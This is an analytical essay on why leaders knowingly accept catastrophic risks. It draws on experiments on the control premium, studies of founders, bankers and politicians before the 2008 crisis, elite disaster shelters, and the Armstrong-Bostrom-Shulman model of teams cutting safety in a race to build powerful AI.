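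Bartling and colleagues had participants choose when to delegate a decision, then price two lotteries that reproduced the payoffs from keeping it and from delegating it. Participants who priced the delegation lottery higher had been giving up money to keep the decision. The large majority did so, and the gap between the two prices averaged about 17%. The gap grew with higher stakes, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as something people do only with small sums.

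The control premium is the expected money a person gives up to keep control of a decision. Owens, Grossman and Fackler measured it with a quiz in *The Control Premium* (2014). Participants estimated their own chance of answering a question correctly and a partner's chance of answering a different one, then bet on one of the two. Based on these estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of cases if they had cared only about money. They actually did so in 64.9%, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings.

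Suppose a correct answer wins $20. A participant thinks she has a 60% chance of answering correctly and her partner has a 66% chance, so she expects $12.00 from a bet on herself and $13.20 from a bet on her partner. If she bets on herself, her control premium is the $1.20 difference, or about 9% of the $13.20 she could have expected. Now suppose her real chance is only 50%. Betting on herself then costs her $3.20 on average, of which $2.00 comes from overconfidence and $1.20 is the control premium.

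In the 2012 working-paper version of *The Control Premium*, participants chose to control their own payoff 20% more often than money-maximisers with accurate beliefs would have. Overconfidence explained some of that difference, and only 34% of it had to come from a desire for control itself. Anyone who saw only the bets and attributed the whole difference to that desire could have overstated it about threefold.

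Other researchers have also found that people pay to control their own earnings, and Gidseg's *The Allures of Power* (2025) treats this as well established. But people who want to control their own money may not want power over others. Neri and Rommeswinkel's experiment on decision rights, *Freedom, Power and Interference*, suggests that people value these rights because they dislike interference from others rather than because they want power over them.

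### Paying for power over other people

Pikulina and Tergiman's *Preferences for Power* tested whether people will pay to decide what happens to somebody else, which is relevant to the study of rulers. In the experiment, one player could pay a fixed fee to set another player's earnings anywhere between $0 and $16.30. The fee bought the payer no other advantage, but a substantial fraction of players were willing to pay it.

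Pikulina and Tergiman concluded that neither a wish to make the other person richer or poorer, nor confusion, nor a wish to send a signal could explain the result. The published article, *Preferences for power* (2020), adds that people valued power more when they determined the other person's outcome directly, and that how much they valued it depended on how much discretion they had.

Gidseg changed the game so that players could choose how much power to buy. Both players began with $12.30, and one could spend up to $2 to alter the other's earnings. If each dollar bought the right to raise or lower them by $3, a player who wanted to add $3 had no reason to spend more than $1. Many players bought more power than they used, and many spent as much in a second game where they could change only the other player's worthless "points". They spent no more when the other player would learn who had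 held the power, so they were probably not paying for recognition.

Gidseg sorted the players by what they did.

| Type | What the player did | Share of players |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | Bought power and never lowered the partner's earnings | 28% |
| Capricious | Raised earnings at least once and lowered them at least once | 37% |
| Malevolent | Bought power and never raised the partner's earnings | 10% |
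| Selfish | Bought power no more than once | 24% |

The capricious players bought more power that they didn't use than any other type did, although on balance they left their partners slightly better off. Some of the selfish players bought power once. When they did, they always raised their partner's earnings, and by more than the other types did when they bought power. If jobs attracted people the way power did in this game, the people who would use them most generously would get them less often.

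People in a laboratory experiment might pay to change worthless points just because they want something to do. Lei, Noussair and Plott (2001), in *Nonspeculative Bubbles in Experimental Asset Markets*, found that people traded much less in an artificial market when they had another activity to occupy them. Gidseg's players might also have spent less if they had had something else to do.

Gomez-Martinez and Herz dealt with participants' preferences about money more directly, and they recruited beyond the student population. For each participant, they first found two ways of dividing money between two strangers that she liked equally well. She might, for example, be indifferent between giving each stranger 2,000 points and giving one 3,000 and the other 1,600. They then asked whether she would pay to choose between the divisions herself or would rather let another participant choose. She had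 no reason to care which division was chosen, so any payment was only for making the choice herself.

Of 1,514 people in Britain, Germany, Mexico, Poland, Portugal and the United States, 41.4% gave up points to choose, 18.8% gave up points to avoid choosing, and 39.8% would do neither. Those who gave up points to choose gave up an average of 8.2% of their 2,000 points. The average across all participants was 2.5%. The method depends on finding two divisions that a person likes equally, which is difficult when their choices are inconsistent, but the average was only slightly lower among people whose choices were completely consistent.

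People who paid more for power cared less about equality when they divided the money. They also tended to think better of army rule and of strong leaders who ignore parliament and elections, and worse of democracy. These are correlations from a single online session, and the participants had no means of governing anyone. Still, they suggest that the task measures something related to politics, which would be surprising if people had paid only out of boredom.

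### Founders who give up value to stay in charge

Company founders face a similar choice with much more money at stake. A young company usually needs investors and experienced managers, who may ask for board seats or the chief executive's job in return. The founders of OpenAI fell out over who would control it. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), the management scholar Noam Wasserman used data on 6,130 American start-ups to estimate how founders' control affects a company's value. He recorded whether the founder was still chief executive and whether the founder controlled the board. Each form of control was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower.

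If the reductions compound, a company whose founder kept both would be worth between 31% and 39% less than one whose founder had given up both. But the founder's own loss may be much smaller. Suppose a company would be worth $50 million without founder control and $32 million with it. If the founder gave up control and gave 80% of the shares to investors and managers, her remaining 20% would be worth $10 million. If she kept control and gave away only 70%, her 30% would be worth $9.6 million. Keeping control would reduce the value of her shares by $400,000 and the value of the company by $18 million.

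The causation may also run in the other direction. A weak company has trouble attracting better managers from outside, so its founder stays. Wasserman's earlier *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003) supports this explanation. He found that founders were more likely to be replaced after their company finished developing its product or raised a new round of money. If successful companies are more likely to replace their founders, the companies that founders still run will be worth less on average, even if the founders do no harm.

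Bennedsen and colleagues (2007) avoided this problem in *Inside the Family Firm*, a study of Danish family firms. A departing chief executive whose first child was a boy was more likely to hand the job to a relative, and the child's sex should have had no other effect on the business. Using this difference, they estimated that choosing a family successor reduced the firm's operating return on assets by at least four percentage points. This is better evidence that keeping control can damage a company, although some parents presumably cared more about giving a child a good job than about control.

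Founder control does not always reduce value. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, found that large American companies still led by their founders beat the stock market by about 8% a year between 1993 and 2002, after adjusting for risk. These founders had survived many chances to be removed, so they were probably unusually able. A founder who refuses to step down may sincerely, and sometimes correctly, believe that she is one of them.

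### Leaders who protect their position from their own group

In five experiments with students, reported in *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power*, Maner and Mead (2010) gave leaders good evidence that their subordinates were useful and then observed whether the leaders used them. The participants led small groups through a task. Some had a secure position, while others learned that they could lose theirs to another group member.

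Most leaders acted in the group's interest. The exceptions were leaders who scored high on a questionnaire about desire for dominance and whose position was insecure. They withheld useful information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member, or kept a capable member away from tasks where that person would have had influence. Leaders with the same desire for dominance did not do this when their position was secure. Because the effect required both conditions, a study of only one could easily have missed it.

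The sabotage disappeared when the group was competing with a rival group. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers are likewise less inclined to hold their country back when a foreign enemy threatens it. Students who risk losing a temporary title are in a very different position from Saddam Hussein with his generals. But they had less reason than he did to fear their subordinates, which makes it easier to believe that a desire for dominance partly explains their sabotage.

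Case and Maner (2014) reported related behaviour in *Divide and Conquer*, where insecure leaders who wanted dominance tried to stop their subordinates from bonding with one another. That study came from the same research group, so it is weaker support than an independent replication would be. The original experiments also date from a time when psychologists commonly used small samples and did not register their predictions in advance.

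Having power might also change how people see risk. In five studies reported in *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006), people who felt powerful, or whom the researchers had prompted to think about power, were more optimistic about dangers. They also said they were more willing to take risks, in one study by having unprotected sex. Anderson and Galinsky attributed the risk-taking to the optimism.

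This finding deserves less confidence than the control premium. Feeling powerful for a few minutes after a writing exercise may have little in common with commanding an army for ten years, and later attempts to change people's behaviour in similar ways have often failed. Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) reported that 42 people took more risks after standing in an expansive "power pose". When Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people, the pose made them feel more powerful but did not increase their risk-taking. In *Many Labs 3* (2016), researchers at about twenty laboratories repeated another of Galinsky's studies, in which writing about having power had made people worse at seeing someone else's point of view, and found no such effect.

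Maner and colleagues had also found nearly the opposite in *Power, Risk, and the Status Quo* (2007). People strongly motivated by power made more cautious decisions when they were given some, especially if they could lose it. This agrees with Chiozza and Goemans's earlier finding that insecure leaders started fewer international crises.

### Whether top jobs attract people who want control

Even if only a minority of people love power, they could be common at the top. Suppose 40% of the population would pay for power, as in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's sample, and that they are twice as likely as everyone else to enter politics. They would then make up 57% of entrants. If they were also twice as likely to win each of two later promotions, they would hold 84% of the highest posts. No one has measured these advantages, but modest ones at each stage would be enough to turn a minority of the population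 into a majority at the top.

The best data on who enters politics come from Sweden, where the armed forces used to test the intelligence of nearly all young men. Psychologists also interviewed the conscripts and rated their capacity for leadership, partly on emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó et al., 2017) linked these scores to records of every municipal politician and national legislator. The politicians scored significantly higher than the population on both intelligence and leadership. They also outscored their own brothers, so a privileged upbringing does not explain the difference.

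These results count against the idea that politics mainly attracts people who could not succeed elsewhere. They are much weaker evidence about whether politicians love power, because the army did not test for that, and a capable, emotionally stable man may love power a great deal. Sweden has strong parties and little corruption, and a system in which winners take everything and losers go to prison would probably attract different people.

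*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer et al., 2018) compared how several hundred serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and ordinary citizens responded to decision problems. The politicians were more inclined than the citizens to keep putting resources into a failing project because they had already invested in it. Their willingness to take risks also depended heavily on whether the same outcomes were described as gains or losses. Politicians seem no better than anyone else at avoiding these errors, but the problems were hypothetical and did not measure how much the politicians wanted to be the ones deciding.

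In a survey by Heß and colleagues (2018), German federal and state legislators described themselves as considerably more willing to take risks than the general public did. That makes sense for people who chose a career in which voters can dismiss them. But the survey did not ask them to bet any money, so their answers may also reflect how politicians like to see themselves.

Other researchers have looked for "dark" traits in leaders, especially narcissism and psychopathy, which involves callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of remorse. Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) assessed 203 American managers and found that eight of them, about 4%, scored high enough to count as psychopaths, several times the rate in the general population. Journalists often repeat this figure, but the managers' companies had chosen them for development programmes, and eight people are too few to establish a rate for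 managers in general.

In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) combined 92 samples and found a correlation of only about 0.07 between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. That accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in who leads. In a similar review, Grijalva and colleagues (2015) found a clearer advantage for narcissists, who are more likely to become leaders, mainly because they are outgoing, but are no more effective on average.

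Narcissistic leaders seem to take larger risks with their organisations. In *It's All About Me*, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007) studied 111 chief executives in the American computer industry. They estimated narcissism from measures such as the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report and his pay relative to the second-ranking executive's. Companies with more narcissistic leaders made more and larger acquisitions, and their results fluctuated more but were no better or worse on average. The measure is indirect, since a company that wanted bold decisions might also give a forceful chief executive more pay and publicity.

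Even good measures of dark traits would not show how many leaders want control for its own sake. A narcissist may want admiration and be happy to let someone else make the decisions. In Gidseg's experiment, the people who spent more on power tended to be more agreeable or more open to new experiences, and neither is a dark trait. A person who wants to run everything because he is sure he can help may be as hard to remove as one who wants to dominate.

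### From a few dollars to a state

The sums in these experiments were tiny. In Gomez-Martinez and Herz's study, the people who paid for power gave up an average of about 164 points, worth 14 British pence. If people will pay only a small fixed sum for control, we can learn nothing useful about rulers from this. But if they will give up a fixed proportion of what is at stake, the same 8.2% of a $1 billion fortune is $82 million. Bartling and colleagues' results with higher stakes suggest that the sum does grow, although no experiment can offer students stakes like a president's.

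Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private Benefits of Control*, studied much larger stakes, using 393 sales of controlling blocks of shares in 39 countries. Buyers paid more per share than the market price, and the difference averaged 14% of the value of the company's equity. Financiers call this difference a control premium too, but it reflects both the pleasure of running a company and the money an owner can extract from it. The difference was larger in countries that protected small shareholders poorly, which suggests that extraction accounts for much of it.

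There is little evidence about rulers themselves. The psychologist David Winter (1987) scored American presidents' inaugural addresses for references to power and influence, and found that presidents who scored higher were more likely to take the country to war. However, presidents do not always write their own speeches, and one who takes office during a crisis with a foreign power will naturally talk more about strength.

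Students may also be the wrong people to study, because few of them have organised their lives around getting power. Gomez-Martinez and Herz's results make it unlikely that only students will pay for power. But the results cannot show how strongly people want it after spending thirty years rising to the top of a party, or whether holding it for a long time makes them want it more. Experiments with ordinary people could easily underestimate how much rulers value control for its own sake.

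A more basic limitation is that no participant could destroy the game. Participants gave up part of their own or their group's earnings for control, but they never risked losing the whole system for it. Using their choices to estimate what risk of breakdown people would accept requires something like the break-even formula, in which the secure ruler accepted a 20% risk. Someone who does not yet hold power but has as much to gain and lose would accept the same risk. If he would also give up 8–15% of the benefits of control to have control itself, as in the quiz experiment, his limit rises to between 26% and 32%.

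That increase is noticeable but small compared with the effect of facing removal. A taste for control might not change a secure ruler's behaviour at all. He will keep control if he does nothing, so the taste raises the value of his current position as well as the value of the prize. If it raises both by the same proportion, his limit stays at 20%.

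## Whether decision-makers see the risk and share in the loss

The people who ran American banks before 2008, unlike the participants in the control experiments, could bring down the system they worked in. The crisis left unusually good records of what these bankers did with their own money, which help to distinguish a knowing gamble from a mistake. A banker who expects a crash should sell his shares and avoid buying a second house, so keeping the shares or buying the house suggests that he expects the boom to last.

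### Why someone else's loss makes a gamble attractive

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. Banks are prone to it because they lend mostly borrowed money, and by law their owners can lose no more than they invested.

Suppose a bank has 100 to lend and owes its depositors 95. It can make safe loans, which will be worth 101 at the end of the year, or risky loans, which have a 90% chance of being worth 104 and a 10% chance of being worth 60.

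| Who gets the money | Safe loans | Risky loans, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 6 | 8.1 |
| Depositors | 95 | 91.5 |
| Total | 101 | 99.6 |

The risky loans are the worse investment, but the shareholders prefer them because most of the possible loss falls on the depositors. Depositors who understood this would demand about 98.9 instead of 95. The shareholders would then average only 4.6, so they would gain if they could convincingly promise to make safe loans. But depositors with government insurance have no reason to ask for more, and neither do lenders who expect a rescue, because the taxpayer would bear the loss.

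This seems to happen in practice. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) studied 61 countries in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak.

Bonuses can add a second moral hazard. For example, an executive who owns $10 million of his bank's shares might have to choose between two strategies. The safe one would pay him a bonus of $1 million a year for five years. The risky one would pay $3 million in each year the bank survives, but carries a 10% chance each year that the bank collapses and his shares become worthless. If the share price otherwise stays the same, the safe strategy is worth $15 million to him and the risky one about $17 million, even though it gives the bank a 41% chance of failing within five years. He would choose the safe strategy if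 he had to repay his bonuses after a collapse, which would reduce the value of the risky one to $14.8 million, or if he instead owned $20 million of shares.

Suppose he takes the gamble and the bank collapses in the third year. He has collected $6 million in bonuses and lost $10 million in shares. An outsider would think he was ruined by his own mistake, although he knew the odds and they favoured him.

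### What the executives of two failed banks had taken out

Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan Chase in an emergency in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September. Many commentators concluded that pay could not have encouraged the risks, because the collapse had ruined the people who took them. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, received $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, lost $931 million, measured from the peak value of his shares.

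In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) added up what the top five executives at each firm had already taken out. The figures are in 2009 dollars and exclude salaries.

| 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of shares left after the collapse | $29 million | none |
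| Value of holdings at the start | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

Neither firm required executives to return bonuses based on profits that later vanished. Both made them wait about five years before selling most share awards, but these executives had served so long that they could sell another old award each year. As a group, they sold more shares between 2000 and 2007 than they still held in 2008.

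These figures refute the claim that the collapse wiped the executives out. They are weaker evidence that the executives gained by taking the risk, because the right comparison is with what they would have earned by running a safer bank. Cayne ended up only about $28 million ahead after nine years, on an initial stake of $360 million. Bebchuk and colleagues also accept that the executives did not expect an imminent collapse, or they would have sold everything they could. They argue only that the pay rewarded executives for accepting a higher chance of disaster at some unknown date, and that this possible influence should be taken seriously. They do not claim to show that it changed any decision.

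In *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, Bhagat and Bolton call the stronger claim the "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis", which holds that pay led bankers to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. In a later article on 14 large American institutions, they reported that chief executives were about thirty times as likely to sell their own bank's shares as to buy them on the open market. But executives who receive much of their pay in shares have to sell some to spend the money or diversify, so an executive who saw no danger to the bank would also sell.

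### Whether larger stakes made bankers more careful

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that among 95 banks, those whose chief executives had more of their own money at stake did worse in the crisis. If bad incentives had caused the crisis, these banks should have done better. The study measured each chief executive's stake as the number of dollars he would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. An increase of one standard deviation in this figure was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007–08. The size of cash bonuses and stock options made no clear difference.

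Chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of them reported no sales during the crisis, and a search of the trading records found none who had hedged their shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the chief executives took risks they wrongly believed were good for their shareholders.

The two sides disagree partly because they measure from different dates, so both sets of figures can be right. Fahlenbrach and Stulz start at the end of 2006, close to the peak, and therefore capture the fall in share prices but not the money executives had taken out while prices were rising. Bebchuk and colleagues start in 2000 and include that money.

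They also disagree about markets. Fahlenbrach and Stulz argue that a chief executive with many shares has no reason to sacrifice the bank's future for this year's profit, because investors in an efficient market would notice and the share price would fall. They accept that the argument fails if investors misjudge the bank. Investors probably did misjudge bank shares in 2006.

Their main result is weaker evidence against the moral hazard explanation than it looks. In the example of the two loans, a chief executive who acted entirely in his shareholders' interests would choose the risky one. Giving him more shares brings his interests closer to theirs, but not to those of depositors or taxpayers. Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge this conflict in their review of earlier research, which includes a study suggesting that underpriced deposit insurance had encouraged weaker banks to tie pay more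 closely to the share price. Olson's encompassing interest has the same limit, since even a large stake in one bank doesn't give its holder a stake in the financial system as a whole.

### What mortgage specialists did with their own houses

Bankers' public statements are a poor guide to what they believed, because they had strong reasons to sound confident. In August 2007, Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG told investors that he could hardly imagine losing a single dollar on certain mortgage deals. Thirteen months later the government rescued AIG. Even a banker's shares in his own firm can be misleading evidence of his beliefs, since he may keep them out of loyalty.

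In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used public records to study the home purchases and sales of 400 people on the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitisation, the business of turning mortgages and other loans into bonds. Most were middle managers who priced, bought or sold these bonds. They compared these transactions with those of 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

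The securitisation managers showed no sign of having seen the crash coming. In 2005, they bought about 12 second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. They were also less likely than either group to sell a home without replacing it that year. After adjustment for age and the number of homes already owned, the gap in purchases with the analysts remained clear, but the gap with the lawyers could have been due to chance. This is good evidence that the managers were no more cautious than other well-paid people, and weaker evidence that they were unusually keen to buy.

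They don't seem to have known about the bubble and bought homes anyway to enjoy their bonuses. Buyers with that motive should have chosen cheaper homes relative to their incomes and kept them, but they did neither. They sold many of their boom-time purchases in 2007 and 2008, and those who had lost their jobs were especially likely to sell. They typically put down about 20% of the price, so their own money was at risk, and they showed no preference for states where a lender cannot pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets.

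Differences within the group also count against the idea that they secretly knew what was coming. People at firms that sold mortgage securities did worse on their own houses than people at firms that bought them, and staff at the firms that suffered most in the crisis did worse than staff at the firms that fared best. If the sellers had known what was coming, both results should have been reversed.

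The study has limits, which Cheng and colleagues mostly acknowledge. It covers middle managers, not chief executives, and an average can hide a few people who saw the danger. The researchers could not tell whether anyone had also bet against housing in the stock market. The managers' decisions about their own homes are also evidence of their beliefs about house prices in general, not about loans to poor borrowers. Lawsuits have since uncovered emails in which people who issued mortgage securities called them garbage. A trader could therefore have cheated his customers without knowingly gambling with the system. He could know that he was selling bad loans and still not see that enough of them would bring down house prices, his employer and his own job.

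### How leaders end up not knowing

Incentives can also produce the mistake. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, found in an experiment that the way experienced bank loan officers were paid distorted their judgement of a loan's risk. A person who earns more by believing that something is safe may come to believe it sincerely. Even his private records would then contain low estimates of the risk, shaped by his pay.

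In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou explained how such beliefs spread. An employee whose job and savings depend on his firm can acknowledge warning signs and help fix the problem if his colleagues respond to them sensibly. If they ignore the signs, the firm will probably fail whatever he does, so acknowledging the danger would only distress him, and he ignores it too. Denial therefore spreads most easily when it does the most harm, and a leader's denial spreads furthest because so many people depend on his decisions. This would help explain why staff of the worst-hit firms made the worst housing decisions, although those firms may simply have hired more optimists.

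Even leaders who want to know about a risk may not be told. Charles Prince ran Citigroup until November 2007, when losses on mortgage securities forced him out. He told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that an earlier warning about $40 billion of these holdings would not have helped him, because they had the highest credit rating and his staff would have put the chance of trouble at one in a billion. Lehman moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, to a policy job in 2007. She later told the same inquiry that Lehman's senior managers had been pushing too hard.

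Rulers may deliberately choose advisers who know less. In *Dictators and their Viziers*, Egorov and Sonin (2011) modelled a dictator who needs an adviser to distinguish dangerous plotters from harmless ones. An adviser who is good at this also knows when he would gain from joining a plot.

Suppose 30% of plots would succeed with the adviser's help, and that he gains 10 by joining a successful plot and loses 10 by joining one that fails. A mediocre adviser cannot tell which plots will succeed, so he would lose 4 on average by joining one, and he stays loyal. An able adviser can tell, and joins only the 30% that will succeed. Threatening traitors with death does not deter an adviser who chooses correctly, because a fallen dictator cannot punish anyone. Egorov and Sonin conclude that rulers, especially weak ones, will therefore sacrifice competence for loyalty.

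Scott Gehlbach, a political scientist, credits them with the first model of this trade-off in autocracies. He is working with colleagues on a version in which the adviser can try to seize power himself. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, emphasises a subordinate's options if the dictator falls. An able official may find work under the next ruler and so has less reason to protect the present one.

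If a ruler chooses his security chief this way, he will probably get poor warnings about foreign wars and failing banks as well. But he should know that he hired a mediocre man and discount the advice, so his ignorance is partly his own choice. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the model's two creators called it a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is a poor basis for precise forecasts. The trade-off between loyalty and competence is also not universal. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) found in *Political Selection in China* that personal ties to the top leadership helped provincial leaders win promotion mainly when their provinces' economies had also grown well, so China's rulers apparently wanted both.

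C. Wright Mills called the American officials who ran the nuclear arms race "crackpot realists", practical men so absorbed in the next step that they mistook a drift towards war for realism and dismissed anyone who asked where it led. On this view, they had the information but were not in the habit of thinking about it.

An episode in Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) partly contradicts Mills. In 1961 Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear planning, drafted a question from the White House to the military chiefs, asking how many people their war plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China. He expected them not to know, but they quickly answered that it would kill about 275 million at once and 325 million within six months. So the planners had worked out where their routine led and carried on. Even so, their estimate was too low because it left out deaths from fire, which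 they considered too hard to predict but which might have outnumbered the deaths from any cause they had counted.

### Shelters, second homes and foreign passports

Money abroad protects a leader who loses his bank or his country. Some rich people have also prepared for far greater losses, and this has made others suspect that they can be careless because they have somewhere to hide.

Some of these preparations are well documented. In 2023 *Wired* obtained planning papers for an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet, with its own energy and food supplies, at Mark Zuckerberg's estate in Hawaii. Zuckerberg, who runs the social media company Meta, has said it is more like a basement. Government files show that the investor Peter Thiel became a citizen of New Zealand in 2011 after spending only twelve days there. He later bought land near a lake in the South Island, but his plans were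 for a luxury lodge, which the local council rejected in 2022. In Kansas, a developer has turned a former missile silo into flats that sell for more than a million dollars.

Nobody knows how common this is. The figure journalists quote most often comes from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who told the *New Yorker* in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires probably had some kind of "apocalypse insurance". He had not surveyed them, and he counted holiday homes they might have bought anyway. The writer Douglas Rushkoff has described a meeting at which five rich men asked him how to keep control of their guards after a disaster had made money worthless. He does not name the men, so readers cannot check the story.

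Their question is a good one whether or not they asked it. The guards would have the weapons, and money might not keep them loyal in a general collapse. Weber considered money alone an unstable bond.

Whether an escape route works depends on what has collapsed. When Bashar al-Assad lost power in Syria in December 2024, he could flee to Moscow because Russia was still functioning and willing to take him. Muammar Gaddafi stayed in Libya in 2011, and rebels killed him. In March 2020, New Zealand closed its border to almost everyone except citizens and residents, so owning a retreat there did not entitle a non-resident foreigner to enter.

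New Zealand might still be among the better places to survive a nuclear war. In *Island Refuges for Surviving Nuclear Winter and Other Abrupt Sunlight-Reducing Catastrophes*, Boyd and Wilson (2023) judged that it could probably grow enough food for its people. But it would struggle without imported fuel and spare parts, and the owner of a retreat there would need a working state to protect his legal claim to it. A private bunker could get its owner through a riot or a few weeks without electricity, but it would be much less useful after a collapse that lasted years, because he would need other people to repair the generators and treat the sick.

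Some technology leaders recognise that their private preparations would not protect them from an AI disaster. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in California he could fly to. In 2023 he said that none of it would help if advanced AI went wrong. Several heads of AI companies have publicly said there is a substantial chance of that happening.

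### When the protection is imaginary

A refuge can make a ruler take more risks even if it would fail him when he needed it. In the break-even formula, the secure ruler accepts a 20% risk of collapse, or 40% if he has a refuge worth 50 to him. If he believes he has such a refuge, but it is really worth only 5 because his guards would desert him, his true limit is 21%. A bid for power with a 30% chance of wrecking the state looks worth 85 to him, which is more than the 80 he already has. He goes ahead, although the bid is actually worth only 71.5 to him and is bad for everyone else too.

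Believing only partly in the refuge has a smaller effect. If he thinks the refuge is equally likely to be worth 50 or nothing, his limit is 27%. The ruler about to fall gets only 10 from carrying on as now, so believing in a refuge worth 50 removes his limit altogether.

The best evidence that protection from personal loss makes people in charge less careful comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bank managers could be personally liable for their banks' losses. New laws kept a wife's property out of reach of her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the law changed. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran found that banks run by men who married after the change borrowed more, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest where the wife had brought a large fortune to the marriage.

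Those bankers had real protection against an ordinary bank failure, which is very different from having a bunker. Nobody has tested whether people with shelters run their companies or countries more recklessly. Some people may build shelters because they are unusually worried about a disaster, and that worry might make them work harder to prevent it. A useful test would compare owners' decisions before and after they got their shelters.

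## Risks taken because of rivals or expected benefits

Leaders with no particular love of power may still knowingly accept a danger that threatens them along with everyone else. They may think that if they don't, a rival will take the same risk and win, or they may expect benefits large enough to make the risk worthwhile. People who build AI often give both reasons, and researchers have tried to work out how much risk each would justify.

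### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

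Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with an e of 0 does not care who builds the AI, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ, because that is the chance that its AI would work. Staying behind would be worth s × (1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of the leader's success. The trailing team therefore tries to overtake when

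s − Δ > s × (1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

So when Δ is below e, the leader's safety is at most Δ/e and the probability of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60%. With e = 1, the probability rises to 80% because the teams mind losing more, even though they are just as capable.

The race leaves the teams worse off than they need to be. At e = 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the other team's is 0.2. If the leader took every precaution and still won, it would get 1 and the other team 0.5, so both would gain from an agreement they could trust. At e = 1, however, the trailing team gets nothing if its rival wins, however safely, so it has no reason to agree.

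Under the break-even formula, a team should accept a risk of up to e (50% when e = 0.5) if a rival would otherwise certainly succeed without a disaster. The leader accepts a higher risk of 60% because the rival has to cut its own safety to 0.2 to have any chance of winning, so stepping aside would leave everyone facing an 80% risk.

This reasoning does not require a desire for power, but a desire for control can raise e. If losing costs a company only some profit, e may be small. If the winner would rule the loser, e could be close to 1 even for someone who does not want to rule anyone. It is also high for a person who cannot bear to see anyone else in charge. It could help to distinguish these two people if the rival offered to accept reliable limits on what it could do with its AI. The person who fears being ruled should then mind losing much less, while the one who wants to be in charge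 would mind almost as much as before.

### More information and more rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know and how many of them there are. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability affects the result more than cutting corners does. The table applies their formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows them all |
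|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance makes the race safer because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a small cut in safety would put it ahead. If it knows that a rival is close, it has a clear reason to cut safety. But when µ and e are both low, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

Adding teams always increases the danger when teams know nothing about any team's capability or know every team's capability. It can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the fewest safety precautions and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 3% to about 1%.

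The model is more useful for explaining why competitors might behave this way than for predicting how likely a disaster is. Nobody has measured e for a real company or government, and some safety work may improve a product instead of slowing its development. In the model, each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot slow down when a rival does.

### Brinkmanship and the Cuban missile crisis

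In the race model, danger is a by-product of haste, but leaders have also created danger on purpose to win disputes. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a leader can credibly take a step that might lead to war by accident, then leave the opponent to decide whether to let the danger continue. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and using such a shared risk to make an opponent give way is known as brinkmanship.

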